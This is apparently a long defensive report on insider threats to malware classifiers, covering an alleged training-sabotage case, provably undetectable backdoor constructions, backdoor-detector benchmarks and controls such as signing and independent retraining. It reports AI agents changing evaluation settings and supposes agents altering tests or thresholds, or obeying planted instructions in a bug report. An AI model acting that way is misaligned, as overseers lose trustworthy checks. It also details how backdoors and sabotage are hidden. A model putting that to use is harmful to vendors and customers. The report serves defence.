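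Tian and his former colleagues disagree about what happened. In a podcast in October 2026, he said he had stopped or frozen another intern's jobs about five times in roughly ten days, using a program GPT wrote for him. He said the intern had been shutting down other people's work and that managers hadn't acted. He admits misconduct but denies poisoning anything.

Five named former colleagues replied with a long statement. They allege that the sabotage lasted from March to July 2024 and affected two projects, one generating images and the other video. 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) summarises the alleged methods, which cover several of the places in the table above:

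- Noise in the weights of a text-reading model that the image project relied on.
- A change to the training algorithm that made the model's errors grow instead of shrink.
- Training steps twice the intended size, while the logs showed normal values.
- Random seeds taken from the current time, so that engineers couldn't repeat a failed run and find the cause.
- Rare failures in which one machine stopped coordinating with the others and froze the whole job.

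The colleagues also say that his scripts restored the dates and permissions of the files they replaced, according to 快科技's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026). The article cautions that these claims come from one side and don't settle the matter. The court's award doesn't establish them either.

Tian's colleagues say the team spent months looking for faults in the hardware, data and code, while Tian took part in the discussions. On 30 July someone noticed that library code on one machine differed from the official version. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used that machine. If their account is accurate, the altered file and ordinary login records exposed him.

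This was disruption rather than a hidden backdoor. Neither side describes a model that worked normally until a trigger appeared, and the projects had nothing to do with security. The colleagues do mention a "back door" on a shared disk, but they mean a way to send commands to computers. A team can notice this kind of sabotage because training fails, even if the cause is hard to find. With a backdoor, training would have looked normal, and the team would have had no reason to investigate.

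Both accounts agree that an intern could interfere with other people's training jobs. A security vendor that gives its whole machine-learning team shared machines and administrator rights would be exposed in the same way, regardless of its rules on who may edit a model.

### Why software agents count as insiders

An AI agent that maintains training code needs permission to change it. If the agent can also start training runs and edit settings, it has as much write access as the engineer it works for, whether or not it has intentions of its own. The example vendor might use such an agent to repair failed runs, update third-party components and adjust the threshold each month.

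An agent can cause harm even when no attacker directs it. In July 2026, five OpenAI agents ran commands on the company's own research computers and changed evaluation settings, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026). An agent told to make a new classifier pass its release tests might alter the tests or the threshold.

Agents also give outsiders a new way to gain access. A human engineer who reads a malicious instruction in a bug report will probably ignore it, but an agent might follow it. An outsider who can get an agent to read their text could therefore gain some of its write access without bribing anyone or stealing a password. The agent itself might also contain a backdoor, as in the *SilentCall* experiments.

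The records may also be harder to interpret. If an agent works through an engineer's account, the code history lists the agent's changes under the engineer's name, along with the engineer's own. An investigator who finds an altered training script may be unable to tell whether the engineer made the change, the agent made a mistake or an outsider misled the agent.

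## Can an insider's backdoor be detected or prevented?

Testing a finished model can expose a clumsy backdoor, but a vendor can't count on it to expose a careful one. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, no practical test works. In experiments, detectors have ranged from nearly perfect to no better than guessing. Prevention is more promising because most of the changes an insider can make affect a file or record that the vendor can protect. No single control protects all of these files and records, however.

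### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a company that pays an outside firm to train a classifier. An insider who trains models for their own employer has much the same power. Honest training is a procedure, Train, that takes labelled examples and returns a classifier h, which answers +1 or −1. A backdoor is a pair of procedures:

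- *Backdoor* replaces Train. It returns a tampered classifier h̃ and a secret key.
- *Activate* takes any input x and the key, and returns a slightly changed input x′ that gets the opposite answer, so that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell h̃ from h. If D is a test that outputs 1 when it judges a model to be tampered with, then

|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]|

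must be too small to matter. An auditor who receives one of the two models at random can then do no better than toss a coin. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which covers any test a company could realistically run. The tampered model must also be as accurate as an honest one, or a simple accuracy check would tell them apart.

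The guarantee has two versions. A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if auditors cannot detect it when they can only submit inputs and see the answers. It is *white-box undetectable* if they cannot detect it even when they can read the whole model, including every weight. Here the terms describe what the auditor can see, not what the attacker knows.

### A signature check beside the model

The first construction works on any classifier. It uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but anyone with the matching public key can check. The insider adds a signature check alongside the classifier and has it treat every input as a message followed by a possible signature. Practically no ordinary input contains a valid signature, so the check almost always leaves the classifier's output unchanged. When the signature is valid, the check replaces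 that output with whatever the insider wants.

To find the backdoor by querying the model, an auditor would have to submit an input with a valid signature, which means forging one. If a random string has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being valid, an auditor who tried a billion inputs a second for a century would have about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of finding a valid one. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.

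Someone who has seen several backdoored inputs still can't make a new one. An analyst who caught one piece of malware with a valid signature could prove that the classifier misjudges that file, but couldn't use it to make other backdoored files for testing.

Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the model, so the backdoor is harder for customers to detect than for the vendor's own engineers. They do show that a small four-layer neural network can perform the check for some signature schemes, so an insider might be able to hide it inside a larger network. Decision trees like the example vendor's are badly suited to this arithmetic. An insider there would more likely put the check in the software around the model, where a code reviewer could find it.

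Retraining may not help either, although it removed some of the backdoors that D'Onghia and colleagues planted. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a neural network, adding one layer, so that it gives the same answers but further training by the standard method doesn't change it. A vendor that tried to update such a model would presumably notice that the training had no effect.

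### Tampering only with the random numbers

The second construction is white-box undetectable, but it applies only to particular learning methods. The main one is called Random Fourier Features. It turns an input x into many wave-like features and adds them up:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

The expression ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ multiplies each number in the input x by its weight in gᵢ and adds the results. The training program draws the weights gᵢ and shifts bᵢ at random and never changes them. It learns only the final weights wᵢ from the data.

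The insider runs this program honestly, on the right data with the right labels, but supplies random weights that contain a hidden pattern. This pattern means that adding the secret key to any input shifts every wave by about half a cycle, which turns each cosine into its negative. If three features contribute 0.6, −0.2 and 0.5, the total is 0.9 and the classifier labels the input "malicious". Adding the key changes the contributions to −0.6, 0.2 and −0.5, so the total becomes −0.9 and the label becomes "harmless".

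The auditor may see the training data, the finished model and even the random weights. To detect the backdoor, they would have to tell the patterned weights from truly random ones. This is the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short distances in high-dimensional grids (lattices). Encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the same lattice problems. A similar backdoor for a simple network with one hidden layer relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, which here means noticing that random data vary slightly more in one secret direction. If someone found a fast solution to either problem, the guarantee based on it would no longer hold.

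Unlike the signature version, this backdoor lets anyone who obtains an input and its altered version recover the key by subtracting one from the other. They can then flip any answer they like. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether one backdoor could have the advantages of both.

### What the proofs don't cover

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that under standard assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". That is true if it means that no test can catch every possible backdoor, but some backdoors may still be detectable.

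The white-box proof covers methods that leave their first layer of random weights unchanged. In most neural networks, those weights change throughout training, and Goldwasser and colleagues didn't establish whether the hidden pattern would survive that. The proof also doesn't cover decision trees. It assumes the attacker can add the key directly to the classifier's input, whereas a malware author has to build a working program with the right feature values.

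An insider who plants mislabelled files in the training data isn't using either construction. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably be detectable, because statistical methods can find traces of them in the model. The proofs also cover only tests of the model itself, so a vendor could still find the altered code, the login record or the malware.

Goldwasser and colleagues also propose a way to disable a backdoor without finding it. The defender adds random noise to each input several times and averages the classifier's answers, so that a small change can't flip the result. The noise has to be larger than the attacker's change, and more noise makes the classifier less accurate. The defence may suit images, where a large change would be visible, but it seems less suitable for programs, because a malware author can add a lot of content to a file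 without anyone noticing.

### How well do detectors work in practice?

The largest test of backdoor detectors is TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes its results. The organisers trained 19,264 models over several years and planted backdoors in about half of them. Research teams received some of the models, were told which ones had backdoors, and built detectors. They submitted the detectors to a sealed server, which ran them on models the teams had never seen.

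The teams settled on two main methods. *Weight analysis* calculates statistics from a model's weights, such as their average and spread, and trains a second classifier to recognise the statistics of backdoored models. *Trigger inversion* searches for a change to the input that reliably switches the model's answer, in the hope of finding the trigger.

Four rounds used security classifiers with clean-label backdoors, and the organisers used SHAP values to choose the trigger features. Two of the four used botnet traffic, with the same poisoning methods. The scores below are AUCs from the first three rounds. Here, AUC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one.

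| Classifier | Example models available to the teams | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware, small network | 120 | 0.99 | – |
| Android malware, small network | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic, larger image-style network | 48 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The first two results are excellent, but conditions favoured the teams, who had dozens of backdoored examples that the organisers had made in the same way as the hidden ones. A vendor worried about an insider has no examples of that insider's work. The vendor could plant backdoors in practice models and train a detector on those, but this largely failed for D'Onghia and colleagues.

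The first botnet round was harder, perhaps because the networks were larger and there were fewer examples. In a separate comparison, weight analysis became less accurate as models grew, because the changes can be more spread out in a large network. Detection also depends on the type of trigger. While preparing the Android round, the organisers tried an existing detector that scored 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against Combined Greedy, a stealthy type of trigger that Severi and colleagues built one feature at a time.

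TrojAI also mostly tested strong backdoors, because the organisers left out models whose triggers didn't work reliably. In one round on language models, every trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time, and four teams detected the backdoors perfectly. When the evaluators ran the same four detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, their results varied widely, and the worst detector was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors mattered much less, typically lowering the AUC by less than 0.05.

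A weak backdoor might be enough for an insider. If it hides only 30% of the files that carry the trigger, an insider who can test files privately could make ten versions of a malicious program and use one that passes. If the results were independent, there would be a 97% chance that at least one version passes.

False alarms complicate detection too. Reese and colleagues found that clean models often learn misleading shortcuts that work like triggers, which they call natural trojans. Skylight's researchers seem to have found one in Cylance's product, where text from a video game made malware look safe although nobody had planted a backdoor. Finding a trigger therefore doesn't prove that an insider put it there, though a vendor should fix the weakness either way.

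Removing a backdoor is also difficult. The programme scored each repair by multiplying the share of the backdoor's effect it removed by the share of accuracy it kept. The best published score was at least 0.94 for image classifiers but only 0.52 for language models. A vendor with good records may be better off discarding a suspect model and training a new one.

All these detectors were for neural networks, so the scores don't show how well anyone could find a backdoor in the example vendor's decision trees.

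### What secrecy costs an auditor

Keeping the training data secret makes it harder for outsiders to plan an attack, but also harder for honest outsiders to check the classifier. An auditor who can't see the data can't look for planted files, check the labels or repeat the training. For example, the filter that Severi and colleagues built against clean-label backdoors groups the training files, so an auditor would need those files to use it.

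The auditor can still test the model and may be able to inspect its weights. Querying alone would miss a backdoor with a signature check, and Banerjee and Aarne think it is unlikely to find simpler ones either. Inspecting the weights is more useful, but the best TrojAI results depended on having many similar models for comparison, which in practice only the vendor has. Customers of a cloud classifier are in the weakest position because they see only its verdicts.

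Secrecy inside the company has a similar drawback. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that different teams work on different data filters, so that no single insider understands the whole system. They acknowledge that this can make the filters worse and concentrate power in the few people who understand it. Those people are also the hardest for anyone else to check.

A vendor can give up some secrecy without publishing its files. It could let an independent auditor inspect the data on its premises. Before each training run, it could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the training set, a short number that changes if anyone alters any file. The fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the files. If something later went wrong, an auditor could use it to check whether the archived data had changed since then, but not whether the data were clean to begin with.

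The vendor could also provide a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed training program correctly, an option Goldwasser and colleagues discuss. An auditor can check such a proof with little computation, but producing one takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers, or the second construction would pass.

Customers can reduce their dependence on any one vendor by using more than one. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI models from several developers and use the models to check each other. A customer could apply the same idea by running two antivirus products, provided that neither vendor licenses the other's engine.

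### Which controls cover which changes?

Banerjee and Aarne wrote their recommendations for companies that build large AI models, but most of the recommendations would also suit a security vendor. The table shows how the main controls apply to the places where an insider at the example vendor could make changes.

| Control | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signed model files | Changes to the model after signing | Everything before signing, and any unsigned settings or software |
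| Independent retraining from records | Edits to the finished model, and altered code on the training machine | Bad data, labels or code in the records themselves |
| Seeds that no single person chooses | Choosing a favourable seed, or supplying patterned random numbers | Every other change |
| Two-person approval | Labels, allow-list entries, official code, thresholds and releases | Changes that look harmless, and two people working together |
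| Tamper-evident logs | Attempts to hide a recorded change afterwards | Actions that no system records, and false records |
| Split duties | Attacks that need access to several stages | Attacks that need only one, such as an allow-list entry |

A vendor can sign the finished model by calculating its fingerprint and signing that with a secret key. The product then refuses to load any model that doesn't match. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most promising defence against someone replacing the real model with a poisoned one, and they also recommend checking the models in use periodically. Signing is much harder to apply during training, because the weights are constantly changing and there is no fixed version to compare them with.

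A signature proves that a model hasn't changed since someone signed it, but the model could already have contained a backdoor. If Cloudflare had signed its files automatically, its faulty feature file in 2025 would have carried a valid signature because the company's own systems produced it. The person who holds the signing key could also be a malicious insider, so the machine-learning team shouldn't control the key.

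The vendor can sign other files in the same way. If it signs the data as they leave the filter and checks the signature when training starts, an engineer can no longer add 20,000 entries unnoticed between the two steps. The threshold, the allow-list and the software that runs the model need the same protection, or an insider can change one of those instead of the signed model.

Banerjee and Aarne treat direct edits to a model's weights as a lower priority because they expect them to leave clear traces. Their examples, setting weights to zero and adding random noise, both damage the model. That reasoning doesn't cover small, carefully chosen edits like those Garg and colleagues made. Comparing fingerprints would reveal those edits too, as long as the vendor had recorded the model before the insider changed it.

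A second team can retrain the model on separate machines, using the recorded data, official code and seed, and check whether the result is exactly the same. This would expose an insider who had edited the finished model or altered a library on one training machine. The match must be exact because two models can agree on millions of ordinary files and differ only when a trigger is present.

Reproducing a training run exactly is difficult for large neural networks, since small differences in timing and hardware can change the result. Banerjee and Aarne say that an auditor who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play, and that recording every step would probably require too much storage. The example vendor's decision trees should take far less computation to retrain and be easier to reproduce exactly.

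But retraining from bad records reproduces the bad model. If an analyst labelled malware as harmless, the original and retrained models learn the same error. Retraining also reproduces Goldwasser and colleagues' patterned weights if the second team reuses the recorded random numbers.

Several people can generate the random seed together so that an insider can't choose it. Each person picks a secret number and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of it. Once all the fingerprints are public, everyone reveals their number, and a fixed rule combines the numbers into the seed. Nobody can steer the result if at least one person picked honestly and kept their number secret until the reveal. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a version of this in which several servers, at least one of them honest, generate the random numbers.

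The team must freeze the data and code before it draws the seed, or an insider could keep making small changes until the seed produced a model they liked. The last person to reveal their number could also work out the result and then refuse, so the vendor should treat a refusal as an incident. The training program must produce all its random numbers from the seed with a standard generator. Otherwise an insider could still supply patterned numbers from somewhere else.

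Another check is to train a few extra models with new seeds. If an insider had picked a seed whose model missed their malware, a model with a new seed would probably catch it, and the malware would appear on a list of files that the two models classify differently. But models trained without tampering also disagree about some files near the threshold, so someone would have to examine the list.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person approve each model release and changes to datasets and filters. This works best when the reviewers can understand the change. A reviewer can read a new threshold or a few lines of code, but can't judge thousands of altered weights by looking at them. Allow-list entries are also hard to assess, even though they are easy to read, because a malicious entry looks like all the others.

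Software agents create a loophole in two-person approval, because an engineer can propose a change and have an agent under their control approve it. Senior managers create another because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, they can often override security controls.

In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it, so if anyone alters an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest storage that allows each record to be written only once. A log can show who changed a label six months ago and which models were trained on it, but it doesn't prevent the change.

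A training log is also only as reliable as the software that writes it. Tian Keyu's former colleagues at ByteDance say that their training logs hid one of his changes. A vendor should therefore keep its logs on systems that the engineers can't modify. It can also wipe each training machine and rebuild it from a clean copy before every run. Reese and colleagues describe a similar approach in Apple's Private Cloud Compute, whose short-lived computing environments remove unauthorised changes whenever they refresh.

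If duties are split so that different people label the files, write the training code, set the threshold and release the model, an insider who needs access to two of these stages must recruit a colleague. However, many attacks need access to only one stage. Splitting duties also makes it less likely that anyone will see how several odd changes fit together, so at least one auditor should be able to read the records from every stage.

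### Can the vendor inspect the data itself?

These controls mostly establish who changed what, but not whether the recorded data were clean in the first place, so Banerjee and Aarne also recommend auditing the data. The vendor would record where each file came from and every change it made to the collection, and would look for ways to trace a model's mistakes back to particular examples. It would also plant known malicious samples to check that the filters still caught them. An insider who knew which samples the vendor used could weaken the filters against everything else.

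For language models, inspection can fail even when the auditor knows what to look for. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model couldn't pick out the poisoned examples after being told exactly how the attack worked. They know of no method for detecting this kind of poisoning. This matters most to vendors that use language models to sort alerts or filter requests. Malware files are easier to check in one respect, because an analyst can run a suspicious program and see what it does. A clean-label backdoor would still pass that test, because its planted files are harmless.

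### How much protection is enough?

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND, ranks defences by the attackers they should withstand. In Banerjee and Aarne's summary, level 3 should stop criminal groups and disgruntled employees with about ten experienced people and up to $1 million. Level 4 should stop a typical operation by a foreign intelligence agency, with about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million. Level 5 should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, with 1,000 people, several years and nearly $1 billion.

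RAND's report is mainly about theft, so it concerns read access. Some of the same measures, such as giving fewer people access to the model, would also limit tampering. But a vendor could keep its weights completely secret and still release a model that one of its own engineers had backdoored. Banerjee and Aarne therefore propose that each level also include protection against unauthorised changes. They think levels 4 and 5 need more research before companies can implement them, and that many of the controls would slow developers down.

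Level 3 is the natural starting point for the example vendor because it protects against a single employee who has a grudge or has been bribed. Signing, two-person approval and separate logs are ordinary security measures that a company can adopt now, and retraining a tree-based model once a month is affordable. A foreign agency that recruited two employees would defeat two-person approval and might also defeat split duties.

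## How should the threat model for a security-critical classifier be written?

A threat model states who may attack a system, what they want, what they know and what they can change. It should be specific enough to help a vendor choose between safeguards. "One person could get 6,000 files a month into our training set through the public feed" is more useful than "Attackers might poison our training data" because an engineer can check the number and a manager can decide whether it is acceptable.

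A vendor can write such a model in seven steps:

1. Name the decision the classifier makes and the cost of each kind of error.
2. List every person, supplier and program that can read or write each component.
3. Estimate how many examples each outside source can add between retrainings.
4. Give each attacker a goal, a budget and a degree of patience.
5. Write down what must stay secret and what would end the secrecy.
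6. Attach a test to each claim.
7. Choose the events that will force a revision.

### The cost of each error

The example vendor's classifier decides whether the product blocks a Windows program on a customer's computer. Suppose a lower threshold would catch 10 more malicious programs a month but raise 200 more false alarms. The change is worthwhile only if a missed malicious program does more than 20 times as much harm as a false alarm.

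Averages like this are a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker chooses which error to cause. A classifier that misses one more program in a million looks as good as before, even if that program is ransomware that a criminal then sends to every customer. The vendor should therefore put a separate cost on each result an attacker might want:

- One chosen malicious program gets through.
- Any malware carrying a certain trigger gets through.
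- The product blocks a popular harmless program.
- Detection gets worse in general.
- The classifier stops working.

General damage may be the easiest of these to handle. Vassilev and colleagues note that a defender can usually detect it from ordinary performance figures, but that these figures barely change when an attacker hides a single program.

### Who has access?

The vendor should compile its access list from its permission systems, because job titles may not show what people can access. At ByteDance, for example, an intern could interfere with other people's training jobs. The list should also include suppliers, such as the company that runs the public feed, the antivirus companies whose verdicts become labels, and whoever maintains the training software. Grosse and colleagues consider the code libraries used in AI projects relevant to security. Programs need their own entries, including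 the labelling script, the account that builds each release and any software agent.

The vendor should record separately whether each party in the threat model can read, write or approve changes. Customers and employees need separate entries because a customer can supply files but can't edit labels.

### How many examples can an outsider add?

The vendor can estimate this for each source:

planted files = files submitted × share the vendor selects × share that pass its filters

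Suppose an attacker uploads 1,000 files a day to the public feed, or 30,000 a month. The vendor selects about a fifth of the feed, so without a filter about 6,000 of those files would enter the training set, or 0.03% of the total. An attacker with 1,000 hijacked computers, each reporting five new programs a day, would submit 150,000 files a month. The vendor selects 1.6% of its customers' files, so about 2,400 of them would enter the training set.

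Uploading files for longer may or may not help the attacker. If the vendor kept every month's files and trained on all of them, a year of uploads would put 72,000 planted files in a training set of 240 million. That is 12 times as many planted files as in one month, but the share would still be 0.03%. Nobody has established whether the number or the share matters more for malware classifiers, so the vendor should record both.

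The vendor can use its own logs to improve these estimates. If an honest contributor regularly uploads 5,000 files a day, an attacker could probably do the same without looking unusual.

### Goals, budgets and patience

Grosse and colleagues argue that both sides weigh costs against benefits:

- An attack makes sense if its benefit to the attacker exceeds its cost.
- A defence makes sense if it costs less than the likelihood of the attack × the loss it would cause.

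For example, if an incident would cost $5 million, a safeguard that reliably prevents it for $200,000 a year is worth buying when the yearly chance of the incident exceeds 4%. But nobody knows the yearly chance of a poisoning attack, so that figure has to be a judgement.

Attackers also weigh one method against another. A criminal in a hurry will probably choose evasion, while a foreign intelligence agency might spend a year preparing a backdoor. A disgruntled engineer may have no budget but can already edit the training code.

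The attacker's goal can rule out some methods. Cinà and colleagues found that some attacks work only if the attacker knows in advance which samples the model should misclassify. Someone who wants to hide malware that hasn't been written yet can't use these attacks and would need a backdoor or an insider.

### What must stay secret?

Every secrecy assumption should come with an event that would end it and a plan for what to do next. For the example vendor, the main ones might be:

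| Secret | What would end it | What the vendor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Which feed files it will select | Someone predicts or leaks the selection | Draw a new random selection after the uploads arrive |
| Filter rules | A leak by anyone who can read the code | Retrain the filter |
| Full feature list | Shipping the feature code, or describing it in public | Redesign the features, which could take months |
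| Cloud model | A leak, or enough queries to copy its behaviour | Retrain the model and limit queries |
| Vetted test files | A leak | Switch to files that analysts have kept in reserve |
| Signing key | Theft | Cancel the key and sign everything again |

A company can also reveal its own secrets. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes attackers who learn which model designs a company uses by reading its staff's research papers and technical blogs. It also describes attackers who repeatedly query a private model and train a copy on its answers, so a cloud model can lose much of its secrecy without a break-in.

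### Tests and revisions

Each claim should have a test that could prove it wrong:

| Claim | Test | Result that would disprove the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor selects a fifth of the feed at random | Upload 1,000 harmless files with a hidden mark and count how many enter the training set | Far more or fewer than 200 |
| The filter stops 95% of altered malware | Give its code to staff who didn't build it and have them try to beat it | More than 5% of their files get through |
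| A backdoor needs at least 10,000 planted files | Plant test backdoors in copies of the classifier, as in *Mithridates* | A backdoor works with fewer |
| No single engineer can release a model | Ask an engineer to try, using a harmless change | The release goes through |
| The released model matches the records | Retrain it from the records on separate machines | Any difference |

If 600 of the marked files turned up in the training set, the selection would favour files of that kind. An attacker using similar files would then need only a third as many uploads as the vendor estimated.

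A successful attack proves more than a failed one, because testers who fail may have missed the best method. Vassilev and colleagues warn that new defences often look very strong until someone tries an attack that the designers didn't foresee. They recommend that designers try to break their own defences and measure accuracy and resistance to attack together.

The vendor should revise the threat model when any of these things happen:

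- It adds a data source or supplier.
- It ships a model or feature code that used to stay on its servers.
- A new team or software agent gains write access.
- A secret leaks or a test fails.
- New research changes an important estimate, such as the number of planted files an attack needs.
- Someone uses a technique in a real attack that had previously worked only in research.

ATLAS can help with the last of these. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS now has monthly releases and a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones. A vendor that retrains monthly could check each release before training the next model.

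### What do NIST and ATLAS supply?

The taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for NIST gives an analyst a common vocabulary and a checklist. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For models that classify things, it lists six capabilities, which apply to the example vendor as follows:

| Capability | Who has it at the example vendor |
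|---|---|
| Control of some training data | Uploaders, customers and data engineers |
| Control of labels, which the taxonomy treats as a possible limit on the attacker | Analysts, but not uploaders |
| Control of the model | Machine-learning and release engineers |
| Control of source code, including random number generators and outside libraries | Engineers, build accounts and library maintainers |
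| Control of the inputs to the finished model | Every malware author |
| Ability to query the model | Every customer |

The checklist also shows where a defence could stop an attack. To use a backdoor, an attacker must control some of the training data, or the model or code, and must also control later inputs. The vendor can't stop criminals from building a trigger into their own malware, so it has to prevent the classifier from learning the trigger.

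But the list has no separate entry for thresholds, allow-lists or the files a vendor uses to test a model. It also leaves ordinary computer attacks, such as those on the platform that runs a model, to conventional security guides. An analyst who used only this taxonomy could miss an insider who exempts one publisher's programs from detection. Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend how much risk to accept, and they say they deliberately leave aside how organisations should decide whether to use an AI system.

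ATLAS is closer to a catalogue of what attackers do. It groups techniques under 16 broad aims, such as gaining access or avoiding detection, and lists possible safeguards. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced three labels for the evidence behind each technique:

- **Feasible:** it has worked in research.
- **Demonstrated:** it has been effective in a test attack or a demonstration on a realistic system.
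- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

In the July 2026 version, MITRE labels evasion, training-data poisoning and altering malicious inputs by hand as Realized. It labels adding a backdoor trigger to an input and calculating the best changes from full knowledge of the model as only Demonstrated. The different labels for manual and calculated changes fit the argument by Apruzzese and colleagues that real attackers mostly don't use gradients.

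MITRE's "Realized" label means that someone used a technique, not that it worked or is common. A broad category's label also may not apply to every method in it. MITRE labels "Manipulate AI Model" as Realized, but that category includes hiding ordinary malware in a model file, which is also Realized. Changing a model's behaviour through its weights or training, which would concern the vendor more, is listed separately as Demonstrated.

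The analyst should also add the case of an employee who already has write access to the model. The "Valid Accounts" entry describes attackers who may gain that access by obtaining someone else's credentials, but this employee doesn't need to steal credentials.

### Full knowledge or typical access?

The hardest choice is how much to assume the attacker knows. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learned how it worked. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system's security should depend only on the secrecy of its keys.

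There is a good case for assuming that the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier. Customers can take a product apart, employees can leak documents, and a vendor may not learn of either for months. A defence that works against an attacker with full knowledge will also work against one who knows less. Cinà and colleagues say that this assumption isn't always realistic, but that it allows a worst-case analysis and is particularly useful for evaluating defences.

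The main problem is that most classifiers have nothing equivalent to a cipher's secret key. A good cipher stays secure after its design becomes public because an attacker still has to find the key. An attacker who knows a classifier's full design and parameters can often evade it without learning anything else. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used learning methods have no security proofs like those for some ciphers. A vendor that rejected every classifier that someone with full knowledge could fool would probably have to reject them all.

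Kerckhoffs's principle also concerns only what an attacker can read. A threat model still has to limit what the attacker can modify, because without such limits it would let every outsider replace the finished classifier.

The alternative is to assume the access that attackers usually have. Grosse and colleagues support this with a survey showing that researchers often give attackers more data and more queries than real companies allow. A vendor that prepares for someone who controls 20% of its training data may spend heavily on defending against an attack that almost nobody could carry out. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the access that any customer has.

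But the access attackers usually have is a poor guide to the unusual attacker who does the most damage. That access can also change overnight if someone leaks a document. Grosse and colleagues found that all six attacks they studied were relevant in practice, so their results don't justify ignoring any of them.

A vendor can test its design against an attacker with full knowledge, then rank its spending by the access attackers usually have. For the test, it asks what each safeguard would still do if the attacker had read everything except the keys. A data filter may add no protection once the attacker has a copy of it, but selecting uploads at random after they arrive still works. So does the secret key that Google added to Gmail's file-type classifier, a design that follows Kerckhoffs's principle.

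A vendor can keep a safeguard that fails this test. The filter still helps against most uploaders, but the vendor should state in the threat model that this benefit depends on secrecy.

To rank spending, the vendor can estimate how much each safeguard saves for every dollar it costs:

value per dollar = fall in the yearly chance of an incident × loss from the incident ÷ yearly cost

Suppose a dishonest allow-list entry would cost the vendor $10 million, and that two-person approval costs $50,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of such an entry from 2% to 0.5%. Two-person approval then saves $150,000 a year on average, or $3 for every dollar spent. Suppose also that a voting defence with a mathematical guarantee costs $5 million and lowers the chance of an equally costly backdoor from 1% to 0.2%. The voting defence saves $80,000 on average, or less than two cents for every dollar spent.

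These figures are invented, and a real vendor's estimates could be far off. But two-person approval would rank higher even if its value were ten times lower and the voting defence's ten times higher. The vendor doesn't need precise probabilities when errors that large wouldn't change the ranking. If they would, the vendor should run more tests before spending much.

### The completed table

The table below applies the procedure to the example vendor. It uses MITRE's three evidence labels, but applies them to the specific attack in each row. "Judgement" means there is no direct evidence of that attack on a security classifier. All entries for safeguards and remaining risk are also judgements, even where experiments support them.

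| Attacker and access | Likely method | Evidence | Main safeguard | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal with a copy of the product | Alter malware until it passes | **Realized:** malware authors already test and revise their files | Cloud checks, other layers of detection and fast updates | High, but usually one file at a time |
| Uploader with a grudge or a ransom demand | Submit doctored copies of a popular program | **Realized** against automated labelling in 2012–2013; **Feasible** against trained classifiers | Test popular programs before release and recognise genuine signatures | Low to medium: hours of false alarms |
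| Uploader who wants one malicious program cleared | Submit variants that engines label harmless | **Feasible** once labels are wrong; researchers haven't got known malware cleared on VirusTotal | Later rescans and duplicate removal | Low |
| Patient uploader | Plant a clean-label backdoor | **Feasible**, with success from almost 0% to 99% | Random selection, upload limits and a clustering filter | Low likelihood, but could last for months |
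| Criminal with hijacked customer computers | Poison the data through telemetry | **Judgement**, though Microsoft reported suspect telemetry in 2013 | Limit how much any group of computers supplies | Low |
| Supplier of training software | Strengthen the effect of planted files | **Feasible** on neural networks | Review each version and block automatic updates | Low to medium |
| Insider with read access | Sell the filter rules or feature list | **Judgement**, though a CrowdStrike insider leaked other information | Secrets the vendor can replace each month | Medium |
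| Analyst or release engineer | Add an allow-list entry or move the threshold | **Judgement** | Two-person approval | Medium, because a bad entry can look honest |
| Machine-learning engineer | Plant a backdoor through the data, code or model | **Feasible** on neural networks | Independent retraining and signed files | Medium, because retraining repeats errors in the records |
| Software agent with write access | Change a test or threshold by mistake, or after an outsider misleads it | **Judgement**, though OpenAI's agents changed evaluation settings in 2026 | Narrow permissions and human approval | Medium |

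The vendor shouldn't rank these threats by evidence alone. Evasion has the strongest evidence, but the vendor can often respond by blocking the file. There is no public example of a dishonest allow-list entry at a security vendor, but one could stay in place for years. Such attacks may be very rare, or companies may not notice or disclose them.

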